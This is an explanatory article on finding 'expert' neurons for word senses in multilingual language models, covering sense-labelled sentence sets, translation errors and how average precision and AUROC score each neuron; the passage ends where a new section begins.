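# Expert neurons for word senses across languages: finding them, steering text with them, and judging the results

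## Neurons, word senses and the claim that some neurons stand for a concept

An expert neuron is a single unit inside a language model whose activity predicts whether text contains a particular concept. The concept can be as broad as sport or as narrow as one dictionary meaning of one word. Three researchers at Apple brought the idea to modern text models in 2020. Two computational linguists at Heidelberg later used it to test whether a multilingual model uses the same units for the same meaning in each language. The work belongs to interpretability, the study of what neural networks learn and how they compute their outputs. Someone who knows which units go with a concept can also force them on while the model writes and see whether the concept appears in the text.

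### From tokens to activations

A language model of the kind at issue here predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. The pieces, or tokens, are words and fragments of words. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a transformer begins by looking up a vector, which is just a list of numbers, for every token. The vector at each position then travels up through a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe it as a shared channel, the residual stream: every layer reads from it and adds something back. An attention part adds information from other positions, so that the vector for "pipe" can come to reflect the word "lead" just before it. A second part, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately and adds

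W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

Here h is the vector at that position, W₁ and W₂ are tables of learned weights, b₁ and b₂ are learned constants, and σ is a nonlinear function applied to each number separately. W₁ turns the vector into one with several times as many entries, and W₂ reduces it to its original size. Each entry of the longer vector is a neuron, and the number it outputs for a given token is its activation. A sentence of twenty tokens therefore yields twenty activations per neuron. Newer models often use a gated variant of the formula, which still includes the longer vector.

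An MLP neuron's row of weights in W₁ determines which inputs activate it, and its column in W₂ determines what it adds to the residual stream when active. Evidence about what activates a neuron is therefore only weak evidence about what it adds, and vice versa.

Researchers define "neuron" differently. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) uses it for any single dimension of any component's output, and notes that other researchers call the same thing a "unit", "feature" or "expert". The Apple group used a broad definition that included units in the attention parts, for a total of 414,720 in GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model from OpenAI. The Heidelberg study, *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (Riemenschneider and Frank, 2025), counts only MLP neurons.

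They study multilingual models, mainly the BLOOM family. A multilingual model is a single network, with one set of weights, trained on a mixture of text in many languages. Standard training teaches it to predict the next token, whatever the language, and includes no explicit objective for aligning the languages, such as matching "house" with "casa".

### One word with two meanings, one meaning in several words

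The English word "lead" can mean an advantage in a race or a heavy grey metal. WordNet, a lexical database of English, calls each meaning of a word a sense and puts each sense in a different set of synonyms, according to the copy of its glossary hosted by DragonFly BSD. Each sense has a key, which Ubuntu's WordNet manual page *senseidx* describes as the word, a percent sign, and codes for the word type, the lexicographers' file containing the entry, and an identifier within that file. The key for the metal is lead%1:27:00 and the key for the race advantage is lead%1:07:02. The 1 marks both as nouns, 27 is the file for substances, and 07 is the file for attributes.

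Homographs are words with one spelling and several meanings, such as "lead", which can mean a metal or the front position in a race. They are useful because the spelling stays the same while the meaning changes. A neuron that responds only to the spelling will be equally active for both senses. If a neuron is active for the metal but not for the race, it must be responding to something else, even if that is only the surrounding words.

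Translation provides the opposite control, because it keeps the meaning the same and changes the word. The metal lead is "Blei" in German and "plomo" in Spanish, while a lead in a race is "Führung" or "ventaja". A neuron that tracks the English spelling has nothing to respond to in these words. The control is imperfect, since related languages share a good deal of spelling ("metal" is the same word in English and Spanish). Still, a neuron that separates the two senses in English and also detects the metal in German and Spanish is a much better candidate for a neuron about the metal than one that has passed only the English test.

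### Existing neurons as ready-made classifiers

*Finding Experts in Transformer Models* (Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff, 2020) defines a concept by example sentences rather than in words. A concept c is a set of N pairs (xᵢ, bᵢ), where xᵢ is a sentence and bᵢ is 1 if the sentence contains the concept and 0 otherwise. For the metal sense of "lead", the positive sentences (bᵢ = 1) use the word in the sense labelled lead%1:27:00. The negative sentences (bᵢ = 0) either don't contain the word or, for a harder test, use it in another sense.

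Researchers had usually looked for a concept inside a network by training a small classifier, called a probe, on the network's activations. Suau and his co-authors instead treated every neuron in the trained model as a classifier, with its activation as its score for each sentence. They measured how well each neuron's scores sort the sentences using average precision, which is high when the sentences with the concept rank at the top. The neurons that sort best are the concept's expert neurons. The search adds no parameters and doesn't change the model; it only requires running the sentences through it and ranking the results. With hundreds of thousands of neurons to test, they expected some to do well, but in a pool that large, a few will also score well by luck.

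Barez and colleagues describe a concept as a distinct unit of information that stays recognisable from one context to another. They use "bank" to show that context may be needed to tell which concept is present, though each concept, once identified, remains the same. Defining a concept by a set of labelled sentences does not guarantee this stability, because the set picks out whatever separates the positive examples from the negative ones. If the sentences about lead the metal mostly come from chemistry articles and the others come from a wide range of sources, a neuron for chemistry will be classed as an expert neuron for lead.

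A later paper by Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff, *Self-conditioning Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022), went beyond the ranking with a bolder hypothesis. Other researchers had steered text towards a topic by pairing a language model with an external classifier for that topic. The Apple group proposed that the model already contains such a classifier, made up of its expert neurons, and uses it when generating text. The term "expert" comes from Geoffrey Hinton's 1999 work on combining probability models by multiplying them. It is unrelated to the "mixture of experts" design in some recent models, where an expert is a whole MLP rather than a single neuron.

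#### Where the idea came from

Both papers cite research on image networks as an influence. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) took networks that classify pictures and scored how well each unit detected labelled visual concepts (objects, parts, materials, textures and colours). For each unit, they marked the image regions where its activation was in the top 0.5 per cent. The score was the area of overlap between those regions and the labelled outlines of a concept, such as lamps, divided by the total area covered by the two. They counted a unit as a detector if it scored above 0.04, a low threshold.

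To test whether single neurons are worth studying, they checked whether random mixtures of units would look as meaningful as individual ones. They took the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, and rotated them, replacing each unit with a random blend of all of them. A rotation loses no information, and a network that undoes it classifies exactly as before, but the number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80 per cent.

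One reason to expect something similar in a transformer's MLPs is that the function σ acts on each neuron separately, which makes the neurons natural axes; the residual stream has no such axes, as Barez and colleagues explain. Consistent with this, Suau and colleagues found in 2020 that GPT-2 Large had more than ten times as many well-detected concepts in the layers that expand the vector inside the MLP as in the layers that write back to the residual stream. The expanding layers have four times as many units, which accounts for only part of the gap.

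### Predicting, influencing, representing

Finding that a neuron is active when the text is about lead is not enough to show that it is the model's neuron for lead. That conclusion involves at least three claims, which need different evidence.

The weakest claim is that the neuron *predicts* the concept, meaning that its activation distinguishes sentences that contain the concept from those that do not. Average precision measures only this. In their comparison of methods, Sajjad and colleagues list the Apple group's ranking among those that make no connection with the model's own predictions. This limitation is familiar from work on probes. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) notes that being able to decode a concept from a model's activations does not imply that the model relies on it.

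A neuron *influences* the output if changing its activation alone changes what the model produces. If the neuron is supposed to stand for a concept, the change should also be in the expected direction, since any kind of damage changes the text. Image researchers were the first to test this too. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) studied image-generating networks and warned that a unit that correlates with an object might not cause it to appear. So they forced sets of units to zero, which removed trees from pictures of churches, and then forced units on, which made objects appear. Objects tended to depend on more than one unit.

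In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) found an airplane unit in a scene classifier trained without object labels. This unit alone could distinguish airplanes from other objects with 85.6 per cent accuracy. They then tested whether units influence the classifier's output as well as predict what is in an image. The network could tell ski resorts from other scenes with 81.4 per cent accuracy, against a chance level of 50. Zeroing the four most important of 512 units for this task, which matched snow, mountains, houses and trees, cut accuracy to 64.0 per cent, and zeroing the top twenty cut it to 53.5. Zeroing those twenty barely changed accuracy over all 365 kinds of scene, which went from 53.3 to 52.6 per cent, so the damage was specific to ski resorts.

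A language model writes one token at a time and reads back what it has written. An expert neuron is scored on its response to input text, but its influence appears in the text the model generates. The Apple group connected the two by assuming that a model that processes its input as being about football will continue with text about football. Their demonstrations offer some support for this. When they fixed the experts for each sense of "lead" at values typical of that sense, GPT-2 Large continued "Once upon a time" with text that mentioned a podium for one sense and nickel, zinc and copper for the other.

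Saying that a neuron *represents* a concept is a stronger claim still, though philosophers differ on how much stronger. According to Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, an internal state represents something if (1) it carries information about that thing, (2) the system can exploit that information, (3) doing so enables robust behaviour, meaning behaviour that survives small changes in circumstances, and (4) the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Yetman does not insist that all four conditions are necessary.

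Information here means how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H is entropy. Suppose half of a set of sentences are about the metal lead, which is one bit of uncertainty. If knowing whether a neuron is active always makes one answer 90% likely, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the neuron carries about 0.53 bits of information. But something can carry information about a thing without representing it. Yetman's example is a street map of Toronto, which also carries information about the ink in stock at the printer's. The map does not represent the ink, because nobody's navigation depends on that information. Similarly, the chemistry neuron from earlier may carry information about lead without representing it.

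Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, adds the requirement that a state that represents something must also be able to misrepresent it. If a neuron stands for the metal lead, then switching it on during a story about a bicycle race should make the model continue as though the metal had come up. The requirement suits this method well because fixing neurons at chosen values is, in effect, a way of producing such errors on purpose. However, the "lead" examples needed 50 neurons for the race sense and 100 for the metal sense. Sajjad and his co-authors distinguish focused neurons, which learn a concept singly, from groups that do so only in combination, and success with 100 neurons at once cannot show which kind they are.

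### Neurons that respond to several things

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond strongly to several concepts that seem unrelated. This is separate from the ambiguity of words, such as the homograph "lead". The most popular explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions by letting them share neurons. But Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons can also arise when a model has enough neurons to give each concept its own.

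If concepts are spread over neurons in this way, a better unit of study may be a direction, which is a weighted combination of many neurons or dimensions that can be measured or changed as a single quantity. A lone neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and all the others are 0. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns a large number of directions by rewriting the model's activations as a sum of only a few of them at a time. Each learned direction is called a feature, but researchers use that word in several ways. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists directions, sparse autoencoder entries and parts of circuits among its meanings.

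Researchers still use single neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) includes one whose description covers both German "kalter" and Spanish "fria", forms of the word for cold. The description is only a label, but it is the kind we would hope to see if neurons in multilingual models responded to meanings.

### "House", "casa", "Haus"

Riemenschneider and Frank turned that hope into a measurable question. A multilingual model could keep separate sets of neurons for "house", "casa" and "Haus", or it could come to use the same neurons for all three, representing the idea of a dwelling and then expressing it in whichever language it is writing. They expected the model to start with separate sets and merge them as training went on, because its capacity is limited and one shared encoding uses less of it than a copy for every language.

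To test this, they ranked neurons for the same concept separately in each language and checked how far the lists agreed at successive stages of training. In the smaller BLOOM model they studied, two languages shared about a sixth of their top 500 neurons on average. But the rankings measure how well a neuron predicts the concept, so two languages could share neurons that detect it and still use different ones to write "house" and "Haus". A neuron could also be on both lists because the Spanish and German sentences share names, numbers or a topic. How to interpret the overlap therefore depends heavily on the sentences, which in this study were English Wikipedia text machine-translated into the other languages.

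## Building sentence sets for a word sense in several languages

The Apple and Heidelberg groups both took their sentences from OneSeC, a collection of Wikipedia sentences in which a program has labelled one noun per sentence with its dictionary meaning. Labelling hundreds of sentences by hand for each of several hundred senses would be slow and expensive. OneSeC is free, but its labels rely on a shortcut that matters a lot for finding neurons.

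### How OneSeC labels a word

Scarlini, Pasini and Navigli (2019), in *Just “OneSeC” for Producing Multilingual Sense-Annotated Data*, assumed that a word keeps the same meaning throughout a Wikipedia category, which groups articles on related subjects. "Spring", for example, occurs in more than 8,000 categories. Under this assumption, it always means the season in articles under Seasons and the metal coil in articles under Mechanics. The program therefore chooses a meaning once per category instead of once per sentence.

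To choose, it collects every sentence in the category that contains the word and ranks the words in those sentences by frequency. It then compares this list with a ranked list of typical words for each sense, which comes from an existing resource called NASARI. If n words appear on both lists, the score is

ln(n + 1) × [sum of 1/(r₁ + r₂)] ÷ [1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/(2n)]

where r₁ and r₂ are a shared word's ranks on the two lists, and the sum runs over all shared words. Take a category whose list for "mouse" begins mouse, cat, animal, vehicle, rodent, mice, mammal. The list for the computer device shares only "mouse", which is first on both, so the fraction is ½ ÷ ½ = 1. The list for the animal shares six words, at less well matched ranks, and its fraction is 0.93. Without the logarithm the device would win. Multiplying by ln 2 and ln 7 gives 0.69 for the device and 1.80 for the animal, and every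 "mouse" in the category gets the animal label.

The program then samples K/iᶻ sentences for a word's i-th sense. The senses follow the order in BabelNet, a multilingual dictionary that includes WordNet and usually lists the most common sense first. With the English settings (K = 700 and z = 2.1), the first sense gets up to 700 sentences, the second 163 and the third 70. Both groups required at least 100 positive sentences per concept, so a word's third sense should rarely qualify. Their results are probably about common meanings, and only about nouns, because NASARI covers little else.

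### How accurate the labels are

Scarlini and colleagues tested their labels only indirectly, by using them to train a program for word sense disambiguation, the task of picking a word's meaning in context. On nouns that people had labelled, the program had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 69.0. The same program scored 70.4 when trained on SemCor, the standard hand-labelled corpus, and always choosing the most common sense scored 67.6.

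The 69.0 for OneSeC is the score of a program trained on it and tested on other texts, not the percentage of its labels that are correct. The program also chose a word's most common sense whenever it had no answer. Without that fallback, it scored slightly higher when trained on OneSeC than on SemCor (64.9 against 63.8). OneSeC is therefore about as useful as SemCor for training such a program, but the scores don't show how many of the sentences for a particular sense are wrong. Suau and colleagues described their 2020 dataset as weakly annotated. Anyone reusing the corpus should read a random sample of sentences for each sense; ten errors in a hundred would suggest a true error rate between about 5 and 18 per cent.

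The program has no option for "none of these senses", so some errors are predictable. For example, one of the Heidelberg concepts is "spite" as a feeling (spite%1:12:00), but most encyclopedia sentences with that noun probably contain "in spite of".

More seriously, the label depends on the subject of the category. If an article on smelting mentions a firm that took the lead in recycling, that "lead" gets the metal label too. The sampling also favours the best-matching categories, with the j-th category supplying a share of sentences proportional to 1/j. If a sense has ten categories, the first supplies about a third of its sentences. The search for a neuron for the metal sense is therefore biased towards neurons for chemistry.

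### Two kinds of negative sentence

In 2020 Suau and colleagues built 1,641 concepts from OneSeC. In 1,344 of them, which they called "sense" concepts, the negative sentences don't contain the word. In the other 297, called "homograph" concepts, the negative sentences use the word with a different meaning. For example, if the positive sentences use "note" to mean a reminder, the negative sentences in a homograph concept might use it to mean a musical note. Each set has between 100 and 1,000 sentences.

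The table gives the score that four imaginary neurons should get on lead the metal.

| The neuron responds to | Negatives without "lead" | Negatives about a lead in a race |
|---|---|---|
| the spelling "lead" | high | near chance |
| chemistry in general | high | high |
| any metal | high | high |
| the metal lead only | high | high |

Only the homograph design rules out a neuron that responds to the spelling. It does not separate the other three neurons, because sentences about races seldom involve chemistry. Separating them would require negative sentences that neither design deliberately includes, such as sentences about zinc from the same chemistry articles.

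Wrong labels affect the two designs differently. Suppose that 50 of 500 positive sentences for the metal are really about races, and that a neuron detects the metal perfectly. Those 50 sentences will rank among the 1,000 negatives, and the neuron's average precision will be about 0.95 instead of 1. In the sense design, a neuron that detects the spelling keeps its score, because the mislabelled sentences still contain "lead" and the negatives don't. Label errors can therefore make a spelling neuron score higher than a meaning neuron.

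In the homograph design, a mislabelled positive is the same kind of sentence as the negatives, so no neuron can separate them. In 2020, Suau and colleagues found that nearly every sense concept had a neuron with an average precision above 0.90 in RoBERTa-Large, a 355-million-parameter model, while the best scores for homographs varied widely. They suggested that homographs may need sets of neurons. That may be right, but some of the gap could come from errors in OneSeC's labels.

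In their 2022 experiments, Suau and colleagues used more negatives than positives, because sentences without a concept vary much more than sentences with it. They chose OneSeC partly because GPT-2's training data did not include Wikipedia. That reason may not apply to other models.

### The multilingual recipe

Riemenschneider and Frank sampled 200 senses from OneSeC, each with 100 to 1,000 positive English sentences. For each sense, they added 1,000 negatives drawn at random from the sentences for other concepts. They then translated everything into each target language with NLLB 1.3B, a 1.3-billion-parameter translation model from a family that covers about 200 languages. They used greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at each step. They used a random subset of 100 senses for their larger BLOOM model and for a small model they trained themselves.

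Each translation keeps the label of its English original, however the labelled word was translated. For example, a sentence about the metal lead would still be labelled positive in German even if the translation did not contain "Blei".

The method is close to the sense design, although the description doesn't mention checking whether the negatives contain the word. Seven words, including "march" and "money", are listed with two senses each. But if the negatives come evenly from the other 199 concepts, only about five in a thousand will use the word in its other listed sense. A neuron that responds to the spelling "march" can therefore still do very well in English, but not in German, where the month is "März" and the walk is "Marsch".

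If every language uses translations of the same sentences, differences between the Spanish and German experts for "earthquake" can't be due to the Spanish sentences describing other earthquakes. But the translations also share dates and magnitudes, so a neuron that responds to these can appear on both lists. Translating a different subset of the English sentences into each language would remove overlap caused by particular sentences, but not overlap caused by numbers, because sentences about earthquakes tend to include them.

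Differences in sentence length can also produce false experts. Both groups keep only a neuron's highest activation in each sentence, and a longer sentence gives the neuron more chances to be strongly active. A neuron that is strongly active on a random 1 per cent of tokens will be so at least once in 18 per cent of 20-token sentences and 33 per cent of 40-token ones. If the positives are longer than the negatives, such a neuron will score above chance without detecting the word sense. It helps to draw the negatives from OneSeC as well, so that both sets have the same source and style, but Riemenschneider and Frank do not report matching them for length.

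### How often the translator picks the wrong meaning

The best evidence on mistranslation comes from *DIBIMT* (Martelli, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), a test of 667 English sentences that each contain an ambiguous word. For each sentence, annotators listed good and bad translations of the word in eight languages. In "He poured a shot of whiskey", "chupito" is a good Spanish translation of "shot", and "inyección" (a medical injection) is a bad one. Accuracy is the number of good translations divided by the total number of good and bad ones.

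NLLB 1.3B averaged 51.3 per cent, ranging from 41.2 in Dutch to 59.0 in Russian. A second version of the same size, distilled from a larger model, averaged 53.9. *Towards Effective Disambiguation for Machine Translation with Large Language Models* (Iyer, Chen and Birch, 2023) reports 47.6 and 50.5 per cent for the two versions on an earlier edition of the test with five languages. Better-known systems also make such mistakes. The commercial translator DeepL turned a sentence about a horse with a blaze between its eyes into a Chinese sentence about a flame.

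These percentages exclude translations that match neither list, which made up 37 per cent of NLLB 1.3B's translations. Roughly a third of the model's translations were therefore known to be good, and just under a third were known to be bad. When annotators reviewed the unmatched output of several systems and extended the lists, average accuracy rose by about 20 points, so many unmatched translations must have been acceptable. However, *Code-Switching with Word Senses for Pretraining in Neural Machine Translation* (2023) cites an earlier finding that omitted, copied and invented words made up about half of the unmatched cases.

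The error rate in the Heidelberg sentences is probably much lower than one in two. The nouns in the test have almost ten senses each on average, and the sense in use is typically about the fourth most frequent, whereas OneSeC mostly supplies first and second senses. Across all systems, accuracy was 34.5 points lower for the rarest group of senses than for the most common sense. But nobody seems to have measured NLLB's error rate on OneSeC sentences, and it could still be substantial.

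The errors are also systematic. Martelli and colleagues found that when a system translated a word with the wrong meaning, that meaning was more common than the correct one more than three-quarters of the time. A sentence set for a word's second most common sense will therefore tend to fill up with translations of its most common sense.

Translation errors can hide agreement between languages, but they can also make languages appear to agree. They can lower the ranking of neurons for the word's meaning and raise that of neurons for the topic or the spelling, which the two languages may well share. If the translator turns the metal lead into "Führung", a neuron that depends on the word for lead won't respond to the sentence, but a chemistry neuron will, because the rest of the sentence is still about chemistry. Leaving the word out has the same effect. If the translator copies the English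 word, a neuron for the English spelling can respond to the German sentence too.

Many senses also lack a single equivalent. The annotators rejected almost 60 per cent of the translations that BabelNet listed for the right sense because they didn't fit the sentence, and had to add two-thirds of the good ones themselves. Searching the German sentences for one dictionary word therefore won't show whether the translation worked. The positive sentences may also contain one English word but four or five German ones. A spelling neuron is then less likely to score high in German than in English, so the two rankings are not strictly comparable.

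There is even less evidence for languages with little training data. The test includes no language comparable to Swahili or Assamese, both of which BLOOM covers, and the amount of data does not reliably predict the results. NLLB 1.3B, for example, did much better in Slovene (56.4 per cent) than in Dutch. If a low-resource language shares few experts with English, the cause could be the model under study or the translator.

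### Other sources of sentences

Correcting the English labels is now the cheapest improvement. Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) report in *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* that the best language models choose the right sense about 95 per cent of the time when given WordNet's list of senses. A small model they released reaches 87.4 per cent on a corrected version of the standard benchmark and costs about $0.13 per million items, so checking 200 senses with 1,000 sentences each would cost about three cents. Relabelling would catch errors such as labelling "lead" as the metal in a sentence about a firm that took the lead in recycling, but the sentences about the metal would still be concentrated in chemistry articles.

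Relabelling also cannot fix a sense distinction that people don't make consistently. On items that models had flagged as suspicious, agreement among three professional lexicographers was only 0.537, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of WordNet's distinctions are fine, such as the one between a week that starts on Sunday and any seven days. When looking for expert neurons, it makes sense to choose meanings that are far apart, such as the two senses of "lead". The two listed senses of "money" are a less promising pair, since both belong to WordNet's file for possessions.

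A general language model can also replace the translation model. The 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 71.1 per cent on the test used for NLLB 1.3B. The prompt can also include the definition of the intended sense, which the researcher already knows from the label. Iyer and colleagues similarly put sample translations of the same sense in the prompt, and also trained models on ambiguous sentences. These methods improved accuracy by up to 15 points. Using a general language model takes more computing per sentence, and someone who reads the language still has to check a sample.

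Using text written in each language avoids translation. *Sense-Annotated Corpora for Word Sense Disambiguation in Multiple Languages and Domains* (Scarlini, Pasini and Navigli, 2020) applied the OneSeC method to Wikipedia in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish, and released more than 15 million labelled sentences. These are free and have no traces of English phrasing, but the category shortcut remains and the subjects differ between languages. Outside English, the settings are K = 200 and z = 2, which gives a word's second sense only 50 sentences. This is half the minimum that both groups required, so a homograph test in German would need more data.

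Hand-labelled corpora avoid the category shortcut, but they are far too small. SemCor has about 87,000 labelled nouns for almost 16,000 senses, an average of between five and six examples per sense. MASC, another English corpus, has a million labelled examples but covers only 100 words, which would suit a careful study of a few homographs. Almost no such corpora exist in other languages, so most researchers would have to pay annotators. Human labels also contain mistakes. When Philippov and colleagues had language models relabel SemCor and retrained older programs on the new labels, the programs improved by several points.

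Human translations avoid most machine translation errors. Europarl, the proceedings of the European Parliament, has about 1.8 million English sentences with Spanish translations, and Iyer and colleagues have published sense labels for a selection of its most ambiguous sentences. A program assigned those labels, and the best programs of that generation were right about four times in five. Nearly all the sentences are about politics, which reduces differences in topic between positives and negatives but leaves few sentences about heavy metals. Europarl also covers only the languages of the European Union.

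Finally, a language model can write the sentences in each language, to a given length and on a given subject. This makes it easy to vary the context, with lead appearing in a church roof, a fishing weight or a pot of paint, and to pair each sentence with a negative about tin or zinc. Sentences that use the wrong sense should be rarer, because the model starts from the definition. The main risk is that generated examples tend to repeat the same situations and phrases, so a neuron that responds to a stock phrase can be mistaken for an expert. Positives and negatives should therefore come from the same model and the same prompt, with only the concept changed.

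## Scoring every neuron as a detector of the concept

To find the experts for a concept, the researcher runs each labelled sentence through the model once and records every neuron's activation at each token. Max-pooling keeps only the highest activation in each sentence, leaving one number per neuron per sentence. For each neuron, the researcher sorts the sentences by this number and scores how well the ordering puts the positives at the top. Ranking the neurons by score gives the list of experts.

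Suau and colleagues scored 414,720 units in GPT-2 Large. For a concept with 100 positive and 1,000 negative sentences, that gives a table of 456 million numbers, or about 0.9 gigabytes at two bytes each. The table is worth saving because most later checks change only the labels or the choice of sentences, so they don't need another run of the model. Software usually processes sentences in batches and pads the shorter ones with filler tokens. Unless the researcher excludes these tokens before pooling, a neuron's highest activation may come from one of them.

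### Six sentences and one neuron

Suppose an imaginary neuron produces these maximum activations for three sentences about lead the metal and three negatives.

| Rank | Sentence | Maximum | Label | Precision so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Old pipes often contain lead. | 4.1 | positive | 1/1 |
| 2 | Lead melts at 327 degrees. | 3.6 | positive | 2/2 |
| 3 | The smelter also produces zinc. | 2.9 | negative | 2/3 |
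| 4 | She wore an apron lined with lead. | 2.2 | positive | 3/4 |
| 5 | The ferry leaves at noon. | 0.8 | negative | 3/5 |
| 6 | He painted the door green. | 0.3 | negative | 3/6 |

Precision at a given rank is the share of positives among the sentences down to that rank. Average precision is the mean of the precisions at the ranks where a positive appears:

AP = (1 + 1 + 3/4) / 3 = 0.92

This equals the area under the precision-recall curve. Recall is the share of all positives found so far, and each new positive raises it by the same amount, here a third.

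A perfect ordering scores 1, and mistakes near the top lower the score the most. If the zinc sentence moved up to first place, precision at the first two positives would fall, and AP would drop to (1/2 + 2/3 + 3/4)/3 = 0.64.

AP depends only on the order of the scores. The ranking would be perfect whether the three positives had scored 300, 200 and 100 or 2.92, 2.91 and 2.901. Two neurons with an AP of 1 can therefore differ greatly in how far apart they score the two kinds of sentence. Anyone who plans to clamp a neuron also needs to know that distance, because it indicates which values are typical of the concept.

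Ties can cause a worse error. A dead neuron gives every sentence the same value, and many sorting routines leave tied items in their original order. If the file lists the positives first, a hand-written AP function will then give the dead neuron a perfect score. Treating tied sentences as a single group fixes this by making the dead neuron's AP equal to the share of positives. Ties are especially common in models whose nonlinear function sets negative inputs to zero.

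### Chance depends on the mix of sentences

A neuron that ranks the sentences at random has an expected AP roughly equal to the share of positives. This chance level is 0.09 with 100 positives and 1,000 negatives, and 0.5 with equal numbers of each. An AP of 0.5 is therefore well above chance on the unequal set but no better than chance on the equal one.

This is because precision depends on the number of negatives. A neuron might exceed a certain activation level in 80 per cent of positive sentences and 5 per cent of negative ones. With 100 sentences of each kind, 80 of the 85 sentences above that level are positive, so precision is 0.94. With 100 positives and 1,000 negatives, 50 negatives exceed the level, and precision drops to 80/130, or 0.62, although the neuron behaves the same way.

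With the Apple group's limits of 100 to 1,000 positive sentences and 100 to 1,000 negative ones, chance AP could be between 0.09 and 0.91. For example, OneSeC has 700 sentences for one word's first sense and 163 for its second. A homograph concept built from these has a chance AP of 0.81 if the first sense is the positive one and 0.19 if the second is. A single threshold, such as 0.95, is a much weaker requirement in the first case.

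Rescaling the score to (AP − π)/(1 − π), where π is the share of positives, partly corrects for this. A chance-level score becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 1. An AP of 0.95 becomes 0.945 when π is 0.09 but 0.74 when π is 0.81. Scores between 0 and 1 are still not strictly comparable, so it is better to draw the same number of positives and negatives for every concept. Comparisons between languages in the Heidelberg design don't have this problem, because each language has translations of the same sentences and so the same chance level for a given sense.

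AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids the problem. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive ranks above a randomly chosen negative. The six-sentence example has nine pairs of a positive and a negative, and the neuron ranks eight of them correctly (the exception is zinc above the apron), so its AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. A random ranking scores 0.5 on average, whatever the mix of positives and negatives.

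AUROC gives a mistake at the top of the ranking the same weight as one at the bottom, so when there are many negatives, a neuron can score well despite mistakes at the top. Suppose 50 of 1,000 negatives rank above all 100 positives, and the other 950 rank below them. The neuron's AUROC is 0.95, although its 50 strongest responses are all to sentences without the concept. Its AP is only 0.45. AP is therefore better for choosing a few neurons to clamp, while AUROC is better for comparing concepts whose sets differ in size. Both come from the same sorted list, so there is little reason not to compute both.

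### What a sentence's maximum leaves out

Max-pooling discards the position of a neuron's peak activation, so a neuron with a high AP for the metal gets the same score whether it peaks on "lead", on "zinc" three words later, or on the full stop. Saving the position takes one extra number per sentence and lets the reader see the peak token marked in each of the neuron's top twenty sentences. Reading those sentences is often the quickest way to discover that a supposed expert for lead actually responds to units of temperature.

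Ignoring position has an advantage in models that read from left to right, such as GPT-2 and BLOOM. In "The lead that thieves stripped from the church roof", only "The" comes before "lead", so no neuron can yet distinguish the metal from the word's other meanings. A neuron for the metal can respond only later, around "stripped" or "roof", and taking the maximum over the whole sentence will pick up that response.

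Averaging a neuron's activations over tokens, instead of taking the maximum, would favour neurons that follow the topic over those that respond briefly and strongly. A neuron that reaches 5 on one token of twenty and is zero on the rest has a maximum of 5 but a mean of 0.25, while one that stays at 0.5 throughout a passage on metallurgy has a maximum and a mean of 0.5. The maximum is the more natural choice for the sense of one word, though a single stray peak can then determine a sentence's place in the ranking.

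Neither the maximum nor AP helps find neurons whose activation drops for a concept. In the example, a neuron that ranked all three positives below all three negatives would separate them perfectly, but its AP would be 0.38. With 100 positives and 1,000 negatives, such a neuron has an AP of 0.05, which ranks it below neurons that can't distinguish the concept at all. AUROC makes it easy to spot by giving it a score of 0. But AUROC will still miss a neuron that is active on ordinary words and drops only on "lead", because the other words keep the sentence's maximum high. To find it, the researcher has to repeat the search using each sentence's minimum instead of its maximum and reverse the ranking.

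### What the 2020 search found

Suau and colleagues scored 221,184 units in RoBERTa-Large and counted how many had an average precision of at least 0.95 for each sense concept. Most concepts had fewer than 50 such units, and the median was seven, or about 0.003 per cent of the total. They concluded that the model dedicates very specific groups of units to different concepts.

The count doesn't justify the word "dedicates". Seven units scored above an arbitrary threshold, and a slightly lower one would admit more. A unit can also be an expert for several concepts, which counting experts separately for each concept doesn't reveal. Some of the seven may only detect the word's spelling, which the sense design cannot rule out. The count is still useful for judging longer lists. If BLOOM resembles RoBERTa at all, most of the top 500 neurons that the Heidelberg group compared between languages must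 be considerably less selective than the best few.

In the 2020 search, the layers of GPT-2 Large that expand the vector inside the MLP had about 3.5 times as many well-detected concepts as the layers that prepare the input to attention, though they have only a third more units. Sense concepts were more common in the early layers than in the late ones, and the decline was steeper in GPT-2 Large than in RoBERTa-Large. Homograph concepts were spread through the network, but few were in the first blocks.

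This pattern may arise because early layers have full information about which word they are processing but have had little opportunity to combine it with its context. Knowing the word is enough to score well on sense concepts, but telling two meanings of "lead" apart requires context, which attention has to bring in first. If this explanation is right, the large number of early experts reflects the choice of negatives more than where the model stores meanings.

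The group then asked whether better models have better experts. They counted a concept as acquired if its best unit scored above a threshold, and looked for the threshold at which the share of acquired concepts best matched the models' published results on standard language tests. This threshold was very high, at 0.997 for sense concepts and 0.985 for homographs. At 0.997, GPT-2 Large had acquired 202 of the 1,344 sense concepts, and the smallest GPT-2 model only 24. RoBERTa-Large had acquired 197 with less than half of GPT-2 Large's parameters.

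The share of acquired concepts correlated with test results at an average r² of 0.833, compared with 0.408 for model size. This result is fragile because each correlation is based on the few models with published results, five for most of the tests and four for the others. The group also chose the threshold that made the correlation as high as possible. They checked that different subsets of the tests led to nearly the same threshold, but they used the same models each time.

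### The luckiest of 414,720

The more candidates a researcher tries, the better the best one will look, even if none of them is any good. This problem affects the whole search, and picking a threshold after seeing the results is a small example of it.

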